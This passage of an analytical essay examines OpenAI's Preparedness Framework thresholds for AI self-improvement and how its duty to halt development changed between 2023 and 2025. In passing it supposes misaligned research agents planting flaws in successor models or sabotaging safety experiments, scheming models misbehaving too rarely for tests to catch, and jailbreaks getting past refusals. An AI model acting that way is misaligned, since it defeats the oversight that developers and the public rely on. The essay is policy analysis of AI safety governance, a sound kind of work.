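Of the abilities that OpenAI once grouped under model autonomy, only AI self-improvement still has thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's research as much as giving each researcher a capable engineer would. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automating AI research. Each definition is one sentence long, and the Critical definition depends on terms that OpenAI did not define, such as "generational", "superhuman" and "several months".

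### High: an assistant for every researcher

A model reaches the High threshold when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024.

This threshold measures a model's "impact" inside OpenAI, whereas the biology and cybersecurity thresholds measure what a model can do or help someone do. Impact depends partly on how people use the model. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents had computing costs of more than $600 a day, while the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. An average of one assistant per researcher could therefore mean ten assistants for a few people and very little help for most. The word "equivalent" probably allows for that, although "every OpenAI researcher"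 suggests a more even spread.

A research engineer builds and runs experiments, and an assistant works under someone else's direction. A model can therefore reach High without choosing research questions, though it has to be better than a beginner. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Judging by the job titles, that is a step below High.

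The 2024 baseline keeps the threshold from rising as AI tools improve. Suppose each new model makes researchers 15% more productive than the previous one did. No single model would help as much as adding a new colleague, but five in a row would double productivity. With a fixed baseline, OpenAI has to count the combined gain from all five.

Hours of work are a poor measure of impact. Kahn reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracked lines of code changed and experiments run. These are easy to count, but a researcher can run twice as many experiments without learning anything more.

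OpenAI relies heavily on tests to rate its models. For instance, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's score at debugging real research experiments with an indicative threshold for High. Testing lets OpenAI judge a model before its staff have used it for months, but the company then has to infer the model's impact from its abilities.

OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster research would go at the High level. The speed-up could be modest, because researchers also spend time waiting for computers to finish training runs. Suppose a new model takes 20 weeks to produce, with ten weeks of human work and ten of training runs that nobody can shorten. If assistants halve the time spent on human work, the total falls to 15 weeks, making research a third faster. That would fit OpenAI's description of High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

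### Critical: two indicators, either of which is enough

To be Critical, a model must be capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI explains as "fully automated AI R&D" (research and development). OpenAI defines this by two indicators joined by "or".

The leading indicator, meant to give early warning, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". This goes well beyond the engineer of the High level, because a research scientist decides what to investigate and what the results mean. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent must surpass the average researcher at OpenAI, the best one, or the whole department working together. It also doesn't say in what respect the agent must be superhuman. An agent might be far quicker and cheaper than any person and still have worse judgement about which ideas to pursue.

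The lagging indicator confirms the change after it has begun. It requires the model to cause a "generational model improvement" (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to do so "sustainably for several months". Wall-clock time is calendar time, however many people or agents are working.

The word "causing" creates an attribution problem. If OpenAI triples its chip supply while its agents are improving, both changes will speed up research, and the framework has no method for separating their effects.

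It is also unclear whether the lagging indicator counts if people are still involved. Full automation may be a separate condition, but OpenAI wrote that the ability is "defined as" one indicator or the other, which suggests that a fivefold speed-up is enough by itself. The answer matters because OpenAI intends to keep people involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". If full automation is required, a company that kept to this plan could speed up research tenfold without ever having a Critical model.

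By late 2026, agents were still some way from fully automating research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). If a project consisted of five such research tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete it unaided about 2% of the time. They could still save researchers a lot of work, so research may speed up long before it is fully automated.

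Conversely, a model could replace every researcher and still miss the lagging indicator for lack of chips, in which case only the leading indicator could make it Critical. In the 20-week example, ten weeks went on training runs that nobody could shorten, so even an AI system that did all the human work instantly would only double the speed of progress. To reach a fivefold speed-up, OpenAI would also have to cut those ten weeks to four.

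### Fifteen months of progress in three

OpenAI's example of the required pace is four weeks for a step like that from o1 to o3. Four weeks is a fifth of 20, so OpenAI was assuming that such a step took 20 weeks in 2024. That roughly matches the gap of about 19 weeks between the releases of the full o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. But the gap between o1-preview, released in September 2024, and o3 is about 31 weeks, and a fifth of that is about six weeks.

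At five times the 2024 pace, each month brings as much progress as five months did in 2024. The amount of progress that accumulates before a model meets the lagging indicator depends on how long "several months" is.

| "Several months" read as | Progress in months at the 2024 rate | Steps the size of o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | about 2 |
| 3 months | 15 | about 3 |
| 4 months | 20 | about 4 |
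| 6 months | 30 | 6 or 7 |

Research at the old pace would have advanced by three months in that time anyway, so over three months the acceleration accounts for the other 12 months of progress. Over six months, it accounts for 24.

OpenAI might not have to wait so long. "Sustainably" can describe a pace that has lasted for several months or one that the company expects to last. Under the second reading, OpenAI could call a model Critical after one or two quick steps, which would already amount to 20 to 40 weeks' worth of progress. The words "capable of" at the start of the definition support the second reading, while the label "lagging" supports the first.

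How OpenAI defines "generational" determines whether it finds that research is running at five times the 2024 pace. Five times the pace for three months is 15 months of progress under any definition. But if OpenAI counted a step 60% as large as the one from o1 to o3 as a generation, a model that took four weeks per step would qualify at three times the 2024 pace. If OpenAI required steps 60% larger than o1 to o3, research would have to run at eight times the 2024 pace to complete each one in four weeks.

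A generation could also be much longer. About 29 months passed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a fifth of that is nearly six months. "Several months" might therefore be too short to complete even one generation, in which case nobody could tell whether the pace was lasting.

OpenAI may already have a suitable measure. Its measures of research output include its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. OpenAI could define a generation as the difference in this index between o1 and o3, and then compare the points gained per month with those gained in 2024. It would then only need to choose a number for "several months".

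### Higher or lower than in 2023

The table compares the thresholds for AI research in the two versions.

| Level | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a codebase that a company uses, as a significant step towards self-improvement | Has the impact of a mid-career engineer assistant for every OpenAI researcher |
| Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up model generations fivefold for several months |

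The 2025 threshold for Critical is higher than the 2023 one in most of the cases that matter. In 2023, a model had to work entirely alone, but it only needed the ability of a competent human team. Under the 2025 definition, the same model qualifies only if OpenAI regards it as superhuman or if enough copies of it speed up research fivefold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, reports that the research organisation Epoch estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The geometric mean of that range is about eight months, so OpenAI's 2023 example, a single twofold gain with no time limit, was worth about eight months of ordinary progress. At five times the ordinary pace, a twofold gain would arrive about every seven weeks, or about two in three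 months and nearly four in six. The comparison is loose because better algorithms are only part of what makes a new generation, but the lagging indicator clearly requires more than the 2023 example did.

The 2025 bar for Critical is lower in one respect. If a speed-up alone is enough, a model that makes human researchers five times as fast is Critical under the 2025 definition, even if it can't run a project by itself. In 2023 it would have been High at most. The change is an improvement because people can lose track of fast research even when a human starts each experiment.

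The 2023 and 2025 High thresholds are closer together. A good mid-career research engineer could write the kind of code change that OpenAI gave as its 2023 example, so most models that meet the 2025 threshold would probably have met the old one. An exception could be a model that reaches the 2025 level through vast amounts of routine work and leaves everything novel to people. It is less certain that models meeting the 2023 threshold would meet the 2025 one, since a model that managed that kind of code change once in ten attempts might have shown the ability described in 2023 without being much use as an assistant. The 2025 wording more closely reflects OpenAI's concern about the speed of research, although OpenAI could test for the 2023 ability quickly.

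### The argument that Critical comes too late

The LessWrong post attacks the Critical threshold in detail. Its author thinks that both indicators respond too late and that nobody can measure either one.

The critic says "we can basically ignore" the leading indicator, because once a model does AI research better than the best humans, it is too late to act. Under the lagging indicator, the critic estimates, about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to respond. The critic adds that Anthropic used a twofold threshold instead of a fivefold one. Six months at twice the old pace would bring only one year's worth of progress.

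The three-year estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that research jumps from normal speed to five times normal, then stays there. Six months at that pace produces 30 months of normal progress, which is rounded up to "roughly" three years. If "several" means three, the total is 15 months. The critic presents six months as a charitable reading of the framework, but a shorter period would be more charitable because OpenAI would have to respond sooner.

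The other assumptions make the estimate too low, and the author admits that they are unrealistic. Suppose research speeds up steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over a year. The pace would average three times the 2024 level, so three years' worth of progress would occur before the six months begin. The six months would then add two and a half more. OpenAI would not call the model Critical until five and a half years' worth of progress had taken place in 18 months. If the pace kept rising to ten or twenty times the 2024 level, as the critic expects, the total would be larger. Three years is thus a fair middle estimate if OpenAI waits until the lagging indicator is met.

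The post is right that OpenAI specifies no metric for a generation, no test for a superhuman scientist and no number of months. It goes too far in suggesting that the uncertainty of existing measurements might hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites Epoch's range for algorithmic efficiency, whose upper end is about three times its lower end. But a fivefold acceleration would cut the halving time from about eight months to about seven weeks, far below the range's lower end of 4.5 months.

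The complaint still has some merit. Epoch's range describes a trend, and an estimate from a few months of data would be much less certain. The critic also points out that many recent gains come from work done after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason and use tools, which researchers measure even less precisely. According to the post, Epoch's own researchers have called the evidence "pretty shoddy". OpenAI could probably tell a fivefold speed-up from none, but it might struggle to tell fivefold from threefold, as the threshold requires.

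By November 2026 OpenAI had not visibly closed this gap. The GPT-6.2 system card has sections on tests for both the High and Critical levels in biology, but only on tests for High in AI self-improvement.

### A threshold based on task length

The critic wants OpenAI to replace the Critical threshold with a number and to let an independent body decide when a model has reached it. The number would come from METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4o for OpenAI in 2024.

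METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR can fit a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The "p50" time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a p50 horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

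Under the proposal, OpenAI would halt when a model's p50 horizon passes two months. The critic reasons that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The critic calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and possibly too permissive, but defends committing to something concrete.

This would have an advantage over the lagging indicator because an evaluator could test a model soon after training, whereas OpenAI can observe a sustained acceleration only after it has happened. A model that succeeded only half the time could still be useful, because a company could run many copies on the same project and keep whatever worked, provided it could recognise good work.

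The horizon also gives a sense of how much progress the lagging indicator might allow. According to the post, the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, 30 months' worth of progress would double it between eight and nine times, taking an eight-hour horizon to about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. If the pace in 2024 was slower, the horizon would grow less, but the model would still be very different from the one with an eight-hour horizon.

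The proposal also leaves a term undefined, since "two months" could mean working time or calendar time. The critic expects models to reach the two-month line roughly two years after May 2026. At a doubling every 3.5 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 116 in two years. The starting horizon would therefore have to be under three hours if two months means full-time work (about 330 hours), or between 12 and 13 hours if it means every hour on the calendar (about 1,460). METR's horizons refer to the time people spend working. A model that started at 12.5 hours would reach 330 in less than a year and a half, leaving over seven months less to prepare than the critic expects.

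METR would also need tasks that take people about two months, and having people complete enough of them for comparison would be slow and expensive. Easily scored software tasks are also not much like research papers, which require someone to find a question worth asking. A model could pass two months on the software tasks and still be poor at producing papers. These are reasons to doubt the two-month figure, but not the idea of setting a number.

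### What OpenAI can say in reply

The three-year estimate applies only if the lagging indicator is what triggers the Critical threshold. Because either indicator is enough, OpenAI would have to call a superhuman research agent Critical as soon as it recognised one, even if research had not yet sped up. The lagging indicator would then serve to catch a model whose ability OpenAI's tests had missed. The critic answers that a superhuman agent is already too late. But such a model does little to accelerate research until OpenAI puts it to work, so stopping at that point would prevent most of the progress in the table above.

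This reply fails if research speeds up before any agent becomes a superhuman scientist. Thousands of agents, each no better than a good engineer, might make research five times as fast. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday makes this look plausible. Only the lagging indicator would then remain, and the critic's estimate would still hold.

The High threshold is OpenAI's main answer to the criticism that it would act too late. OpenAI generally defines High as the point where a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, but for self-improvement it calls High a "milestone" instead. The company wrote that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model is Critical, and must have made significant progress on them by High. Writing about OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that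 the whole point of a Preparedness Framework is to track risks long before they become problems. For self-improvement, High does give OpenAI an earlier point at which to prepare.

OpenAI can also act between the two levels. It bases its ratings on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as on test scores. It promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also requires additional safeguards during development for models it forecasts will become Critical. If OpenAI took that last commitment seriously, it would respond while progress was accelerating toward a fivefold pace, without waiting for that pace to last several months. But OpenAI can't forecast when a model will become a "superhuman" scientist without deciding what that means.

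There is also a case for a threshold higher than twofold. Researchers with good tools might double their pace while still checking everything they do, and a company would then have little reason to stop. OpenAI says it fears research that outpaces oversight, so the right threshold depends on how long oversight takes. If a thorough safety review takes six weeks, reviewers can keep up with a new generation every ten weeks, which is twice the 2024 pace, but not with one every four weeks, which is five times that pace. They would fall behind at a little over three times the 2024 pace. OpenAI gives no such reasoning for choosing a fivefold threshold.

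The High threshold's usefulness as a warning depends on how long it takes to get from High to Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026, and Kahn reported that the company aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, about 16 months later. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. It might not meet the 2025 definition of Critical, because it need not be superhuman, but it would come close to the full autonomy that was enough for a Critical rating under the 2023 definition. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

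## The duty to halt development, in 2023 and since 2025

When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must keep it from the public and must also stop making it more capable until certain conditions hold. OpenAI first wrote this duty to halt in 2023 and has since rewritten it. The version in force since April 2025 requires a halt at a later point than the first and uses a vaguer test of safety, but OpenAI can no longer end a halt by showing that a safeguarded copy of the model does badly in tests.

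### The 2023 rule

In 2023, OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without safety measures, and to keep developing it only if the rating with them, the post-mitigation score, was High or lower. A model rated Critical without safety measures could therefore stay in development if those measures lowered its rating to High. OpenAI's examples of such measures included restricting the model to trusted users, training it to refuse requests and removing material from its training data.

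The rule applied even if OpenAI only expected a model to reach Critical before mitigation, in any category. OpenAI then had to have sufficient measures ready by the time the model reached that level. To anticipate this, it promised to test before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute", which counts gains from better algorithms as well as from extra chips, more than doubled. A training run that raised effective compute sixteenfold would have involved about four rounds of tests.

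OpenAI exempted work that makes a model safer. It also promised to focus the whole company on the safety problem and to resume work on capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. The exemption is sensible, since a company that dropped all work on a dangerous model could not make it less dangerous. But safety work can be hard to separate from other work, as Zvi Mowshowitz warned at the time. For example, training a research model to report its failed experiments honestly makes it both easier to oversee and better at research.

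If a model was Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that it would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, even if its post-mitigation score was good. Zach Stein-Perlman later called the sentence stating this requirement "very frustrating" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the requirement, taken literally, was nearly enough for safety and probably difficult to satisfy, but OpenAI did not explain how it would tell whether a model met it or how sure it had to be.

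OpenAI told the SAG to recommend measures that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety. Pausing development would be "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". The SAG would therefore look for a way to continue before it recommended stopping, which is consistent with the rule.

Mowshowitz's reaction to the rule was "No no no no no!" He objected to counting safety measures once a model is Critical, unless they work continuously. He argued that training is dangerous because a model that can hack its way out of a computer system may do so before anyone has taught it to refuse. He wanted OpenAI to reduce the underlying ability until the model was safely below Critical, or at least to isolate the model and stop training it. He conceded that his objection was weaker for biology, where a model might be safe if nobody asked it for anything dangerous.

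In his December 2023 post, Stein-Perlman at first approved of OpenAI making development, as well as release, depend on test results and saying in advance what each result would require. A day later he withdrew most of this praise. He still liked the structure, but he feared that the High and Critical thresholds were so high that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. If so, the duty to halt would be useless in the case it was meant for. He also pointed out that Anthropic designed its tests to give warning slightly below the level of ability that worried it, and he did not consider OpenAI's promised forecasts a real equivalent.

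### The example of a Critical level six months away

The 2023 framework ends with two hypothetical scenarios, and one shows how the duty would work in cybersecurity. In it, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting its models. The team updates its forecasts and now expects a new model to reach Critical within six months, once training finishes. Because the risk is severe and developing fast, the team asks for an urgent review.

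If the SAG accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees, OpenAI must stop training and developing the model until it has measures that will keep the post-mitigation risk at High or below. It must also protect the model from anyone who now has a reason to steal it. The SAG agrees on the measures with the relevant teams. The chief executive must approve them, and the board can overrule the decision. Each month the Preparedness team tests the model with and without the measures, until it concludes that they are sufficient. An outside auditor then confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI may take the model to Critical only after these steps.

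The scenario thus ends with OpenAI going on to build a model whose risk is Critical before mitigations. The 2023 duty set a condition for developing such models, and OpenAI never presented it as a ban on them.

The checkpoint would have been difficult to run properly, because OpenAI had to approve the safety measures before the Critical model existed and so could test them only on a weaker one. A sandbox that contains a model fairly good at hacking may not contain an excellent one, and more tests on the weaker model would not show whether the sandbox would hold.

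The example is also stricter than the rule it illustrates. Suppose OpenAI makes the forecast in January, the model needs six more months of training to reach Critical, and the safety measures take eight months to build. Under the wording of the rule, OpenAI could train until July, wait until September for the measures, and then continue. Following the example, it would stop in January, restart in September and reach Critical the following March. A company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to prefer the wording of the rule.

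### The 2025 rule

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI moved the duty into the table that defines the thresholds. The only instruction next to the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

For cybersecurity, OpenAI has to specify "safeguards and security controls standards", so a written standard seems to be enough. The row for self-improvement differs only in omitting the word "standards", which makes the duty slightly more demanding because OpenAI has to name actual safeguards that would meet the standard. The difference may be a drafting accident. OpenAI does not say in either row that the safeguards must be working before the halt ends.

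Under OpenAI's general rule, a system at Critical must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Section 4.4 of the framework, on internal use and further development, extends part of this rule to models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. OpenAI writes that these models, like those already at Critical, present "severe dangers" and need additional safeguards and security controls during development. These measures must protect against outsiders, OpenAI's own staff and the model itself if it is misaligned.

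OpenAI did not describe what such safeguards would look like, and its appendix on safeguards and security gives examples only for High. Stein-Perlman concluded that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at that level, and he wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed. If he was right, OpenAI could not honestly specify sufficient safeguards, and a halt would have no foreseeable end.

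OpenAI probably did not expect to use the instruction, since it planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical. An update that included a Critical standard would have met the condition in advance, so no halt would have followed. The instruction was a fallback in case a model reached Critical before such an update, as Astra did.

### The two rules compared

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
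|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches Critical before mitigation, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A model reaches Critical; a forecast leads to extra safeguards, but not expressly to a halt |
| What must stop | Work that makes the model more capable | "Further development", without saying of what |
| What ends the halt | Measures that bring the risk down to High, and reasonable assurance that continuing is safe | OpenAI specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
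| Exemptions | Work that makes the model safer | None stated |
| Alignment evidence | Dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to | No particular evidence, but safeguards must be robust to misalignment |
| Test of sufficiency | A post-mitigation score of High or lower | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

What must stop is especially important for self-improvement. In 2023 OpenAI mostly wrote about halting development of the model that had reached the threshold. In 2025 it did not specify what "further development" covered, so the phrase could mean work on that model alone or all of the company's work on more capable models. The narrow reading would be enough for biology, since a model does not get better at designing pathogens once OpenAI stops training it. But a model at Critical for self-improvement is dangerous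 because it can build other models. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could stop training it, set thousands of copies to work on a successor and still comply. At the speed in OpenAI's definition, that successor might arrive in four weeks. Only the broad reading would slow the process that OpenAI says it is worried about.

The 2025 instruction omits the 2023 exemption for safety work. Read literally, it would stop OpenAI from training a Critical model to be safer. This is probably harmless, since nobody is likely to have intended it. But the omission also removes the line between permitted and forbidden work. OpenAI would have to draw that line during a halt, when it would have most to gain from defining safety work broadly.

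Both versions say little about alignment evidence. The 2023 condition was at least a definite claim about how a model would behave. In 2025 OpenAI offered a longer discussion, but it concerns High. It lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and "one or more" of them may be enough for each route to harm:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
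- It applies human values reliably in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access it would need to do harm.

The first claim could not hold for a model that fully automates AI research, since such a model works on its own by definition. The last would be hard to maintain, because AI research requires running code and using a lot of computing power. That leaves oversight and the two claims about the model's character. Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the claims about character, because OpenAI seemed to think it could establish them by watching how a model behaves in tests. He argued that a scheming model could behave badly so rarely that it would never do so in a test. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000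 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a company that gives the model a million tasks a day, it would happen about ten times daily.

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". This requirement goes further than the framework, which does not yet include it, and is closer to what Mowshowitz asked for in 2023.

### Why OpenAI stopped re-running its tests

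OpenAI gave its most direct explanation for the change in the last row of the table. Under the 2023 framework, it would run its capability tests on the model first without safety measures and then with them, and it would consider the measures effective if the second score was low enough. In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced this with an assessment of each safeguard, and in the list of changes it called the earlier method a "flawed approach".

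The flaw is easiest to see with refusals. On a test of 100 questions about making a biological weapon, the original model might answer 90 correctly, while the safeguarded version refuses 98 and answers two correctly, so the score falls from 90% to 2%. The safeguarded model still has the knowledge, and a user can try to get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. If one attempt in fifty works, a user will need about fifty attempts to get an answer. Stein-Perlman called the old method "totally inadequate" for this reason, writing that safeguards usually work when someone just asks the question but are not robust.

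OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test the safeguarded model under the worst conditions it knew of, which could have included jailbreaks. But a capability test can't measure most other safeguards. If OpenAI checks customers' identities, or monitors users and bans those who ask for help with weapons, the world is safer but the model's score doesn't change.

The old method could also have overrated a weak safeguard against self-improvement. If OpenAI had required a person to approve every training run, the model could no longer have done AI research "fully autonomously", as the 2023 definition of Critical required, and its post-mitigation rating might have dropped to High. The rating might have dropped even if a busy employee approved every request, which would have added no safety. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about the 2023 sample scorecard, in which a model could no longer buy servers after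 mitigation. He wondered what measure could prevent such purchases without being undone by better scaffolding.

Since 2025, OpenAI has chosen safeguards by first identifying the ways severe harm could occur. For each one, it picks a safeguard, a way to measure how well that safeguard works, and a level of performance the safeguard must reach. For example, to test an AI system that monitors research agents, OpenAI suggests training a deliberately hostile agent and checking whether the monitor catches it. OpenAI collects the results in a Safeguards Report, and the SAG judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

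This is a better way to find out whether a safeguard works, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because "sufficiently minimize" isn't tied to a published scale as the post-mitigation score was. OpenAI wants monitors to catch hostile agents at "a high recall rate", which could mean 90% or 99.99%. When OpenAI announced the new version, it described "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. Stein-Perlman thought the phrase was almost meaningless, since any dangerous ability by definition calls for reducing its risk sufficiently. Both are partly right, because OpenAI asks for better evidence than before but doesn't say how much is enough.

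### What a High rating requires

The framework has never required OpenAI to halt development at High. In 2023 it required OpenAI to harden its security by the time a model reached that level, because refusals and monitoring are useless once a thief has copied the model's weights. It also required OpenAI to hold back release until safety measures had lowered the risk to Medium. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as such a measure.

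The 2025 duties differ by category.

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

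OpenAI's wording on security became firmer. In 2023 it wrote that hardening "might" involve steps such as limiting access to a short list of named people, and Mowshowitz complained about the use of words like "might" in this context. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "will require" certain practices for High models, including strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. Mowshowitz replied that a company at the frontier should be doing most of these things already. Stein-Perlman found it hard to judge security from general principles and suggested a more concrete principle, that downloading a model's weights should be really hard even for staff.

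The 2025 framework made the requirements for releasing a model capable of self-improvement much lighter. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to bring a model rated High for autonomy down to Medium before releasing it, either by making the public version worse at AI research or by limiting who could use it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can leave the ability intact and offer it to everyone, provided that nobody can steal the weights. Mowshowitz wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI would be fine with giving the world access to a model rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating in November 2026.

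There is a reasonable case for the lighter duty. OpenAI names no immediate harm that a customer could cause with a model at High in this category, and most customers lack the computing power to train a frontier model. But some customers work at rival AI companies that have it, and they can use the model to speed up their own research. OpenAI would then be shortening the time that everyone, including itself, has to prepare for Critical.

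The lack of safeguards against misalignment is harder to justify. A research assistant at High writes and changes the code that trains later models. If it were misaligned, it could plant a flaw in a successor or spoil a safety experiment while being used only inside the company. Stein-Perlman wished that internal use of such a model triggered the misalignment safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote that "something's not right," noting that OpenAI introduces those safeguards by saying that several categories pose this kind of risk, but requires them in only one.

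OpenAI's general rule might close the gap, because it requires any covered system at High to have "robust and effective safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the associated risk before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI counts important agents used only inside the company as covered deployments. On this reading, a High research agent needs whatever safeguards its risks call for, and the row in the table is only a minimum. The column's label, "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", supports this reading, since guidelines need not be complete.

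Someone at OpenAI who wanted to do less could argue that the self-improvement row lists no immediate harm at High, so there is little "associated risk" to minimise. The document supports either this reading or the stricter one. OpenAI could have made the stricter reading explicit by copying one line from the cybersecurity row.

In practice, the cybersecurity row may require misalignment safeguards for most models that are strong at AI research. A model that is very good at programming also tends to be good at hacking, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was already High for cybersecurity before the company had released any model rated High for self-improvement. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, whatever its research ability. The requirement would miss only a model that was strong at research but mediocre at hacking. OpenAI might also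 require a misalignment report under its Research Category for long-range autonomy, but Stein-Perlman thought it unclear when that would apply.

### Whether the duty became firmer or weaker

The case that the 2025 rule is firmer is strongest for the period before OpenAI has written a Critical standard. Suppose the SAG finds that a model is Critical for self-improvement. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could add restrictions, retest the model and continue training if it scored High, provided that OpenAI also had the required evidence of alignment. Under the 2025 rule, training stops immediately and no test score can restart it. The 2025 instruction is in the self-improvement row itself, so readers don't have to combine a scorecard with a governance section to find it. The 2025 version also omits the earlier statement that pausing is a last resort.

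The argument that the duty is weaker since 2025 begins with the word "specified". OpenAI writes the Critical standard and decides which safeguards would meet it. If it finished writing the standard, the instruction in the table would no longer require a halt, even if the safeguards were months from completion. The 2023 text had no equivalent, because measures that existed only on paper could not lower a model's score.

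This objection is correct about the table but not about the whole framework. If the new standard called for an isolated data centre that took six months to build, OpenAI would still be bound by its general rule that risks at Critical must be sufficiently minimised during development. It could hardly continue training without the data centre and claim to have followed that rule. But OpenAI explicitly requires a halt only while the standard is missing, not while the safeguards are. The word "sufficiently" would leave a company under pressure room to argue that interim measures were enough for the time being.

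Mowshowitz called the 2025 approach "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but then wrote that it was "not a functional change". He was mainly discussing High, but his reasoning applies to Critical as well. In 2023 OpenAI had not said how it would lower a model's risk, so readers could hope that it would remove the dangerous ability. In 2025 it stated that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". OpenAI may always have planned to keep the ability and put safeguards around it, but in 2025 it gave up the possibility that it might do something stricter.

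Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted the 2025 version's provisions by how strongly each one pushes people to act, from "allow" to "demand", and counted a provision as a demand only if nobody could work around it. They found that OpenAI requests safety measures but demands none, because its leadership can reject the SAG's advice. By that standard, "halt further development" is a request, and the 2023 rule would be too, since the chief executive also had the final say then. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt both versions, but it can't show that one is weaker than the other.

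Stein-Perlman called the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk of misalignment. In his view, OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together and had given real space to the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But because OpenAI did not say how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked, he thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment". His judgement covers the whole document, and most of the improvements he lists concern High. He thought the 2023 version was better on forecasting, because in it OpenAI had suggested that it would predict when a model would reach a threshold and prepare accordingly.

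For self-improvement, forecasting matters more than the word "halt", because a halt that waited for the lagging indicator would begin after much of the acceleration had taken place. Mowshowitz argued that thresholds this high make sense only if a company acts when it thinks it might reach them. OpenAI still requires extra safeguards once it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and these could include a pause. But it has dropped the explicit duty, described in the 2023 example, to stop development based on a forecast, and it no longer promises to test at every doubling of effective compute.

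The SAG also decides for itself when to order a thorough investigation of a model that seems close to Critical. Stein-Perlman suggested adding a safety buffer to test results to allow for capabilities that better tools might reveal. The buffer's size would matter, given how much new tools had raised o3-mini's score.

The warning time for self-improvement also gets shorter as the danger grows. In the 2023 example, OpenAI had six months to prepare for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity. If AI research sped up fivefold after such a forecast, six months of expected progress would take a little over five weeks.

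## Who decides, when the rules can be relaxed, and what makes them binding

The duty to halt applies only once OpenAI has found that a model is Critical, so how strongly it binds OpenAI depends on who makes that finding and who can overrule it. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

### From test results to a decision

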